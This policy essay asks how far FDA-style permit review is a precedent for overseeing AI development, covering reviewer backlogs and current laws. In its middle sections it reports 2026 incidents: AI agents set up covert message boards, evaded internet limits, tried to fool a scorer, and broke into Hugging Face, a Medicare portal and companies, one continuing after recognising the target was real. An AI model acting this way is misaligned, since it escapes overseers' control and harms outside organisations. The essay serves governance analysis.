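# How far permit-based regulatory review is a precedent for overseeing AI development

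## How a permit requirement turns a shortage of reviewers into delay

In many industries, a company needs government permission before it can bring a new product into use. An American drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined its trial results and approved the drug. Aircraft makers and nuclear reactor operators work under comparable rules. Trained reviewers must examine each application, and when an agency employs too few of them, applications arrive faster than they can decide them. A backlog forms, and the products reach the public later.

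Some people who worry about the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) development hope that, if humans have to check each new AI system, a shortage of people able to do so might slow the technology much as it once slowed drugs. That effect would depend on several conditions that hold for drugs but may not hold for AI.

A government could require a permit before a company trains an AI model, before it deploys the model internally or before it releases the model. A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Training is a computation, usually done in a large data centre, that adjusts the weights until the model performs well. A training run is one such computation, whether it creates a model or changes what an existing model can do. Internal deployment means that the company's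 own staff use the model for coding or for research towards the next model. Release means that people outside the company get access, either through a service that the company hosts or by downloading the weights. Most of the argument about permits concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's regulation of drugs "approval regulation". Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test a product before a further activity, such as selling it, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may carry out all, part or none of that activity. Both the testing and the decision based on it are necessary. A town that sells a trading permit to anyone who pays the fee doesn't meet the definition, because it learns nothing about the goods. Collecting test results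 without the power to stop a product doesn't meet it either. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, for example, required developers of certain AI models to report some test results to US officials but gave those officials no veto.

Even the FDA combines the two halves for only some of the goods it oversees. Its inspectors check food, but a new food product generally needs no approval, as Carpenter (2024) observed in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same argument. The draft's definition covered only testing before marketing. The published definition covers testing before any later activity, which is useful for AI because it includes both market approval and development permits. A product needs market approval before a company may sell it or release it to the public. An activity during research or development needs a development permit before it may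 begin, even if nothing is ever for sale.

The FDA can dictate how companies run their trials because they can't sell a drug without results the agency accepts. Companies know that the agency's bar for launching a product is probably higher than their own, so they test more than they otherwise would. Since the newest drugs earn the most, even a rich firm has reason to stay on good terms with the people who will judge its next application. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), written after a workshop with specialists on the agency, also attributes the FDA's power to companies' need for its approval. Once a drug is on sale, the company needs much less from the agency, and the institute finds that the FDA's record of protecting the public gets worse from that point on.

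A company with a promising molecule tests it on animals and, with the FDA's permission, on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease. Phase II and III trials look at safety and effectiveness in people who do. The FDA follows the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company. The company then combines the results with manufacturing data in a long new drug application. *Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process* says that review normally cannot start until the whole application is in, although the agency accepts some drugs for "rolling" review, section by section. Reviewers examine the trial results, settle the wording of the label and inspect the factory. *Special FDA designations for drug development* gives the agency's target as ten months for a standard application and six for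 a priority one, meaning a drug that promises a significant improvement in treatment. If the FDA approves the drug, the company may sell it, though the agency often orders further trials, collects reports of side effects and can still take the drug off the market.

When a regulator has too few reviewers, a company waits longer for a decision after submitting its dossier. During that wait, the company has paid for the trials and has a finished product but can't legally sell it.

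Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make such a regime workable for drugs:

- The regulator can identify the regulated unit, the thing a permit is for. With drugs it is the molecule.
- The regulator can identify the firms. Trials are expensive and a patent needs an owner, so the companies involved are usually well known.
- Tests exist that find and measure the risks. Specialists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and can put probabilities on it.
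- Outsiders can see that a firm is testing, since trials involve registration, hospitals and independent statisticians.
- Outsiders can see that a firm is developing and selling. A patient who wants an insurer to pay for a drug needs one that the insurer recognises, which makes a secret product hard to sell.
- The industry is small enough to watch, and doctors and other professions help to enforce the rules.

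The regulator helped create several of these conditions. Drug law helped define what counts as a new drug, and trial methods developed alongside the agency's demands for them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore treat the poor fit between AI and some of these conditions as something policy and experience might change, and they say outright that they are not offering a proof of impossibility.

### What more reviewers did to drug approval times

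A 1992 law provides unusually good evidence that a shortage of reviewers delays products. Drug approval had been taking about 31 months on average. Congress was worried about the backlog of applications and the patients who were waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The act let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on faster review. The fees were meant to add roughly 600 full-time staff beyond those funded by the ordinary budget, according to the Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, and the large drug companies supported the fees.

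Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, measured the time from first submission to approval for all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022. The median was 26.6 months before the act, 12.9 months between the act and a further law of 2012, and 9.9 months after that. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002) reported yearly medians from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001 for standard drugs and from 20 to six for priority drugs. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) concluded that the fees had paid for more reviewers, who had brought new drugs to Americans sooner.

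This before-and-after comparison has some known weaknesses. It counts only drugs that the agency approved, so the medians leave out an application that waited three years and then failed. The measured time also includes the time the company takes to answer the agency's questions, as an article from the Cato Institute (2002) points out, so the applicant causes some of the delay in any given case. Other things changed besides staffing. The agency worked to target dates for its decisions, and the 2012 law opened faster routes to more drugs. The share of new drugs that used at least one special designation or expedited route rose from about half to about three quarters. The last drop, from 12.9 to 9.9 months, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reviewer numbers.

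Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) provide better evidence because they looked at staffing directly. They examined 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money the agency had for staff seemed to matter far more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies. The effect was visible several years before the fees began, so times fell when reviewers were added even without the new law. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) therefore presented the study as a blow to the act's reputation, and perhaps it was. The researchers estimated that approval would still have taken around 24 months if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level.

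The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 extra staff describes staffing levels the agency has actually had, and it should not be extended far beyond them. At that rate, 600 extra staff would cut review time by about 20 months, whereas the median fell by about 14 between the first two periods, and a few hundred more would bring review time to zero. Review is also the shorter part of the regulatory process, and hiring more reviewers does not speed up the trials that come before it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Carpenter and Ezell also see the main cost of approval regulation in these trials.

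Some critics thought the faster reviews compromised safety. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals* (Lurie, 2002), a statement for the consumer group Public Citizen, cited GAO's finding that companies had withdrawn a higher percentage of new drugs for safety reasons since the act. It added that FDA physicians surveyed by the group had named 27 drugs from the previous three years whose approval they had opposed. A reviewer's objection does not prove a drug unsafe, and Public Citizen had been attacking the act for years. Still, the complaint raises the possibility that reviewers had used part of the old delay to scrutinize drugs.

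### The same shortage under two rules

Some invented numbers show what the permit requirement contributes. Suppose an office can review four frontier models a year and developers submit six.

If the law requires approval before release, and developers submit six models a year to reviewers who can handle four, the line grows by two models a year. After three years, six models are waiting, and a developer who joins the line then will wait 18 months for its review to start. More generally, with *a* submissions a year and room for *c* reviews, the line after *t* years holds (*a* − *c*)*t* models and a newcomer waits (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c* years. In this example, the wait grows by half a year for every year the shortage lasts.

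If the law does not require approval, developers who finish six models a year can release all six without waiting. If the office can review only four of them, the other two go out unreviewed.

| After three years | Approval required | Approval not required |
|---|---|---|
| Models submitted | 18 | 18 |
| Models reviewed | 12 | 12 |
| Models released | 12 | 18 |
| Models released without review | 0 | 6 |
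| Models waiting | 6 | 0 |

The reviewers have done the same work in both columns. Their shortage delays releases under a permit requirement, whereas without one it leaves a third of all models unreviewed but delays nothing. Doubling the office's capacity to eight reviews a year would clear the permit backlog in another three years and let models out sooner. Without the requirement, the extra capacity would allow the office to review every model but wouldn't change any release dates.

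The example oversimplifies by assuming that reviewers take models in order and approve every one, and that developers keep submitting six a year however long the line gets. Real applicants may give up, or submit fewer and bigger products, and a regulator under pressure may review less carefully. On the estimate for 1980 staffing, the FDA's delays would have levelled off at two years rather than growing indefinitely. Changing these assumptions alters the length of the line, but without a permit requirement there would be no line.

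One number is the same in both columns for a less comforting reason: developers have already trained all 18 models.

### Calls for an "FDA for AI"

The comparison between AI and drugs predates current AI systems. Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in the 2010s, arguing that some algorithms, like complex drugs, are black boxes whose behaviour people must learn by testing. The comparison reached a wide public at a US Senate hearing in 2023, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of AI companies, asked for an FDA-like regime to evaluate large-scale deployment and balance risk against benefit. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted in the AI Now Institute's survey of the debate, soon responded that licensing was a recipe for technological stagnation.

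The institute declined to say whether the United States needs a new agency. It thought FDA methods were best suited to particular applications of AI, where someone can check whether a product does what its seller claims, and poorly suited to general-purpose models. It also noted that AI companies faced no requirement comparable to the premarket approval that gives the FDA its leverage.

By 2026 the proposal had support from inside the industry. Amodei wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a release based on the results. His main precedent is the aviation regulator, though he also compares AI with cars and drugs. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research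 underlies much of modern AI, said on a podcast that companies should have to convince a federal regulator before releasing a model, as drug companies do. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that the drug process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he told The Guardian he wants very good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm.

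These people want the testing and the veto, and a wait for reviewers would be a side effect. Most of those who write about backlogs see them simply as a drawback, as Congress did in 1992. In his essay, Amodei asks for the power to block AI models, but a few paragraphs later he warns that AI will soon produce so many drug candidates that they will overwhelm the FDA, and he proposes reforms to prevent delays. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, argues at length for copying the agency but still lists its slowness among its failings, along with a long decline in the number of new drugs per dollar of research.

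Javorsky also describes the case that comes closest to showing that delay can be a safeguard. In 1960 an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany, reached Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month on the job. Kelsey thought the safety data inadequate and refused to approve the drug, despite dozens of visits from the company that hoped to sell it. In 1961 reports of children with severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe. Javorsky gives an estimate that the drug injured at least 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey's refusal largely spared the United States.

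The delay did protect people in that case, because the decisive information arrived while the drug was still off the American market. But Kelsey had read the file and was holding out for better evidence. When a file sits unread because there aren't enough staff, a harmless drug is delayed as long as a dangerous one, and no one learns anything in the meantime unless news comes from elsewhere. Anyone who hopes a shortage of reviewers will make AI safer is relying on this indiscriminate kind of delay.

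### What the argument has to assume

To get from drug backlogs to slower and safer AI development, six things have to be true. For drugs they mostly are.

1. **The harm comes after the step that needs a permit.** An unsold pill in a warehouse poisons nobody.
2. **The law requires the permit.** A drug company may not decide that the line is too long and start selling.
3. **Delaying that step delays development.** A drug company develops drugs in order to sell them and earns most from the newest, so a late approval plausibly holds up what comes next.
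4. **The thing reviewed stays the same.** The molecule in the pharmacy is the molecule from the trial.
5. **A refusal keeps it out of circulation.** Americans could not easily get thalidomide from someone else.
6. **Tests tell reviewers enough to decide.** Trials on large numbers of patients can reveal how often a drug damages the liver.

Two of the premises determine whether a shortage of reviewers slows development. It does not if the law requires no permit, or if developers can keep building while a finished model waits for review. The other four premises concern safety. Even if development slowed greatly, people might still be harmed because the danger arose before anyone applied for a permit, or because the model changed after approval, leaked despite being refused a permit, or passed a test that missed the problem.

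The conditions that Carpenter and Ezell list bear mainly on the last three premises. Their point about an identifiable unit concerns whether the thing reviewed stays the same, their points about visible firms and visible development concern whether a refusal holds, and their doubts about measuring AI risk concern what a reviewer can learn from tests. These points all bear on whether a regulator could run a permit regime. When they turn to AI, Carpenter and Ezell also raise the question of where the harm arises, but it is not among the conditions they draw from drug regulation. A regulator could meet all of those conditions and decide on time, yet still require the permit only after the dangerous step.

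A difference between drugs and AI models counts against the precedent only if it breaks one of the six premises. The difference between a chemical and software doesn't do so by itself. The ability to copy a model's weights in full can matter, because it affects whether refusing a permit keeps the model out of circulation. Some breaks are also easier to fix than others. If the law doesn't require a permit, a legislature can add that requirement. But it can't decide when a model first becomes able to do harm, and if that happens before release, its remaining option is to require the permit earlier.

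## Harm that arises in training and internal use, before any release

Before a drug goes on sale, it can injure trial volunteers but no one else, so an agency that controls sales controls most of the danger. Whether the same is true of an AI model depends on what harm the model can do, and to whom, before the company releases it.

### What a model can reach at each stage

Training usually starts with the model learning to predict text from a stored collection of documents. During this phase it has no tools and takes no actions. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts large numbers of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet, require a computer, so developers give the model a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that carries out the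 actions the model chooses. A model that works through a task with tools in this way is called an agent, and a developer may run thousands of agents at once, many of them copies of the same model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that had no internet access but could fetch software from a server inside the company. That server could connect to the internet to download the software, so an agent in training could get online if it got past the server's controls.

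Evaluation uses the same kind of sandbox, often with fewer protections. When a company releases a model, it usually adds safeguards such as monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Evaluators switch some of these off to find out what the model can do without them. A developer may also have a contractor test the model in an environment the contractor built. Companies test models during training, after training and after release.

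Market approval applies only to release, after which the model can reach whatever its customers connect it to and many more people can try to misuse it. But during internal deployment, the model can already reach the company's own code and computers, perhaps including the systems that will train its successor.

### METR's argument of January 2025

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, argued in January 2025 that AI companies and outside evaluators, including METR, had focused too much on testing before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* begins with products for which such testing works well. Crash tests protect car buyers, and choking tests protect children who play with toys. The main danger from these products is to their users.

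A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, and METR describes three ways this could happen before release. Someone could steal the weights and use them to do harm. Employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company or persuading people to help it. METR thought this last kind of harm was possible even during training. A test just before release would come too late to prevent harm that had already occurred.

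The risk of theft also makes training harder to undo than internal use or release. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing the service, and stop internal misuse by ending internal use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if the company has switched the model off.

METR compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strict security long before anyone uses them. It wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to protect weights better, monitor internal use and disclose more about unreleased models.

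METR conceded that testing before release can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to spread knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and it called such tests probably necessary. It also argued from what could happen, without an example of an unreleased model harming an outsider, though eighteen months later there were several.

### OpenAI's agents in training and evaluation

The trouble at OpenAI began on 8 May 2026, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept going and tried, without success, to get online through the company's software server. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note on the server asking whether other agents had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message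 board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. In its technical report on these events, OpenAI also says that, also in May, agents in an unrelated research project used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

In June an experimental internal OpenAI model was tasked with finding the Australian government's spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When it had difficulty getting the figures, it entered parts of a Medicare statistics portal without permission. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model obtained internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patient records. The company's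 models also entered the systems of three other Australian public bodies.

OpenAI said this happened "during internal training and evaluation", which does not specify which stage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, during evaluation. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

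The most serious incident took place in July, during an evaluation of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They set up a new message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first reported that they were trying to get the test solutions.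 The scorer didn't perform the check the agents were trying to get around, so their effort was wasted.

Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) contrasted Sol with a more capable "pre-release" model, which implies that customers already had access to Sol. On 19 July, agents running another internal model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research computing.

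The training in May and the attack in July are connected. OpenAI trained the internal research model during the period when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. The company later found in its records that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Some of the cheating had earned reward, so training had reinforced it. Training therefore led directly to some unauthorised access and probably made the model more likely to behave this way later.

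People at OpenAI saw parts of this early. One team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

The evidence for this account is uneven. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They had over a thousand complete transcripts, but had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Investigating the events in training and checking OpenAI's report were outside their scope, so the story of May depends on OpenAI's own account. That account is somewhat easier to believe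 because it is unflattering to the company.

In a later training incident, an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run.

### Breaches in tests run by contractors and governments

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest to April. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several AI companies. Claude's instructions described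 the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its written reasoning recognised that the system was real, and it continued.
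- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

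The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing. Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on sale when it was tested.

Google and Meta had similar cases. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google's Gemini model entered the protected systems of three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that, according to Google, Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. Google saw no need to announce the incidents publicly because it believed its safety checks had worked.

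Meta told CTV News and other outlets that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing unnamed sources. One of them said the model had altered the hacked company's internal systems.

These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one contractor's mistake can account for incidents at three developers. Irregular says that the same problem affected several AI companies and that it has since fixed the problem. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a model with bad aims. That seems fair for most of the runs, but less so for Opus 4.7.

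OpenAI's incidents are harder to explain this way. In July the agents got past controls meant to keep them offline. In the training runs in May and on the Medicare portal in June, nobody had asked the models to hack anything.

### Whether a release permit would have applied

| Incident (2026) | Model | Released at the time? | Stage | Damage | Would market approval have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
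| OpenAI training runs, May | Research models | No | Training | Unauthorised internet access | No |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Experimental OpenAI model | No | Evaluation, or possibly training | Non-public files, credentials and aggregate statistics; no patient records found | No |
| Hugging Face, July | Internal OpenAI research model | No, and never meant to be | Evaluation | With Sol: 41 servers, credentials, four private code repositories | No |
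| Hugging Face, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently yes | Evaluation | Took part in the above; some private data copied | To its sale, not to this test |
| Anthropic, from April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Unknown | Evaluation with Irregular | Credentials; access to several hundred rows of data | Not to this test |
| Anthropic, from April | Claude Mythos 5 | Unknown | Evaluation with Irregular | Malicious package on 15 systems; one company's credentials | Not to this test |
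| Anthropic, from April | Internal research model | No | Evaluation with Irregular | One company's application | No |
| Google, May | Gemini, version unknown | Unknown | Evaluation by Irregular | Entry to three companies' systems | Not to this test |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Muse Spark 1.1, per unnamed sources | Unknown | Evaluation with Irregular | Changes to one company's systems, per one source | Not to this test |
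| OpenAI, 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | Training | Unauthorised query to an outside chatbot | No |

A market approval rule would not have covered any of these events, because none of them was a sale or a release. OpenAI would not have had to apply for approval of the models it meant to keep internal, so a regulator would have had no chance to refuse them. OpenAI would have needed approval to release GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but it could still have run the model in its own tests, whatever the regulator decided.

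The released version of a model may also be the one least likely to behave like this. After the July attack, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in the same evaluation when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. If both companies are right, a reviewer who examined only the released version could correctly find it safe and still miss the version that did the damage.

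Supporters of release permits could reply that permits also give a regulator influence over earlier stages, as the FDA has over drug trials. An AI regulator could ask how a developer had contained a model during training and refuse approval if the answer was poor. A developer that needed approval for other products would have reason to be careful even with models it planned to use only internally.

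This is a good reply, but it depends on the regulator finding out what happened. Australia heard about the Medicare breach nearly three months late. Fortune (2026), writing about OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board, noted that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The threat of a refusal also works only by deterrence, and OpenAI already had strong reasons not to let its agents attack another company but hadn't realised that they could.

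### Reasons to review models at release anyway

The damage in 2026 was limited and consisted of stolen credentials, copied code and data, and a lot of repair work for the affected organisations. None of the companies reported injuries, and none of the incidents resembled the catastrophes METR had in mind. None involved the theft of weights or an employee misusing a model, which are two of METR's three dangers. The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but they reveal little about how bad such harm could get. They also don't show how often it happens, because the known cases are only those that somebody noticed and made public.

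Misuse by customers begins at release, and it can be just as damaging. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder, probably after money, who built an automated tool around an AI coding chatbot and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. A reviewer probably wouldn't have refused to approve an ordinary coding chatbot. But a permit for release at least comes before this kind of harm, which could matter enormously for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Of the four dangers that Amodei wants testers to look for, cyberattack and biological weapons mostly involve outsiders who get hold of a model, while loss of human control and automated research can arise inside the company.

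The testing needed for a permit could itself cause harm. To decide on an application, a regulator would need measurements of how dangerous a model is, and most of the 2026 breaches happened during such measurements, with safeguards off. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In one, it used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. The institute thinks one cause may have been that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

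A permit regime would probably lead to more tests of this kind, at more organisations. The tests are still necessary, since without them nobody would know what the models can do. Anthropic concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run. A rule that required tests before release without setting standards for containing them could cause some of the incidents it was meant to prevent.

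The same gap affects what a backlog could achieve. A backlog would have the benefit of preventing customers from misusing a new model while its developer waited for review, but the developer could keep using the model internally and testing it without safeguards. The wait wouldn't reduce that danger, though it might not add much to it, because companies also test models internally after release, as OpenAI apparently did with Sol.

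## Whether any law requires approval of an AI model

A shortage of reviewers can delay a release only if the law makes the developer wait for their review. As of December 2026, US federal law, the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require a company to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model, one that can do many jobs, such as writing code and answering questions. China comes closest to requiring approval, but only for services open to the public.

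Some products that contain AI do need approval. The FDA, for example, reviews whether medical devices that use AI work for their medical purpose. It does not decide whether a company may release a general-purpose model.

### Approval and the rules that resemble it

Several kinds of rule give officials some hold over an AI model, and people often confuse them:

- Prior approval means that the company may not go ahead until an authority agrees.
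- Notification means that the company must tell an authority what it is doing but may then carry on.
- Disclosure means that the company must publish information, such as test results, or hand it to officials.
- An audit means that someone independent checks whether the company's account is true.
- A power to stop a model afterwards lets an authority order a company to withdraw something it released without asking.

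If a law requires prior approval and officials are short of staff, the model has to wait. Under notification or disclosure rules, the model is already in use while the developer's filings go unread. If there are too few auditors, some models go unaudited, unless the law requires a completed audit before release, in which case the developer has to wait. Where officials can only stop a model after release, a staff shortage helps the developer because officials take longer to find a reason to act.

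Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes a set amount of training computation. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model later, but the developer does not have to wait for permission at any point in between.

### What the main rules require

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies can show compliance by signing and following a Code of Practice. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the Act and the Code with two American state laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. A company that has signed the Code must give regulators a detailed report on a high-risk model when it puts the model on the market. But the company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable.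 Regulators therefore learn the details at about the time the public gets the model, after the company has already decided that it is safe enough.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are nearly identical. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California defines these incidents narrowly, mostly by deaths and injuries, which helps explain why OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose its agents' use of the German wiki.

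Both state laws also require a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", and must send officials a confidential summary of the internal risks every quarter. California also protects employees in certain safety roles who report dangers.

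New York adds a registration requirement, which looks more like a licence than anything else in the two laws. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. The filing is due before development, earlier than under most proposals for an "FDA for AI". But the statement identifies the developer and doesn't cover how dangerous the model might be, so the requirement falls short of approval regulation for the same reason as the town's trading permit.

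President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with models that have advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. Some officials had compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, but the signed order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

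An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House postponed the signing in May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. If a backlog keeps government testers from finishing in that time, the developer can release the model anyway. In the earlier invented example, two models a year would be released unreviewed, and none would wait longer than a month.

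A developer can also decline to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, points out that the order contains no penalty for staying out, though doing so might make it harder to win government contracts. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, from CBS News, reports that officials had finished the detailed framework by 3 August but would not describe its contents.

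China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could sway public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but the internet regulator has used it to decide which services may launch. Baidu, for instance, opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public in August 2023 only after the authorities had cleared it. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company can run a model internally without filing anything under the measures.

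| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does release need approval? | Requirements for internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | No. Notification, then a report at launch; the Commission can order withdrawal later | Disputed. If the Act applies, mainly a general safety framework and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | In force | No. Published transparency report | Risk assessment before "extensive" use; quarterly confidential summaries |
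| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No. Published transparency report; the developer must register | As in California |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary framework completed in August | No. Up to 30 days' government access if the developer agrees | None |
| China's interim measures | In force since August 2023 | In practice yes, for most public chatbots | None if the company offers no public service |

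### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act probably covers it, with one exception.

The EU AI Act arguably covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. It applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's own use. An internal coding assistant for a developer's staff in Paris would seem to qualify. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign developers whose systems produce output used in the EU. On that last ground, it might apply even if the model ran in California and only its answers reached the Paris office.

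However, these provisions refer to AI systems, while the duties that matter most here apply to general-purpose models. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do a job. For models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. A developer could argue that a model it uses internally has never been placed on the market, so the duties don't apply.

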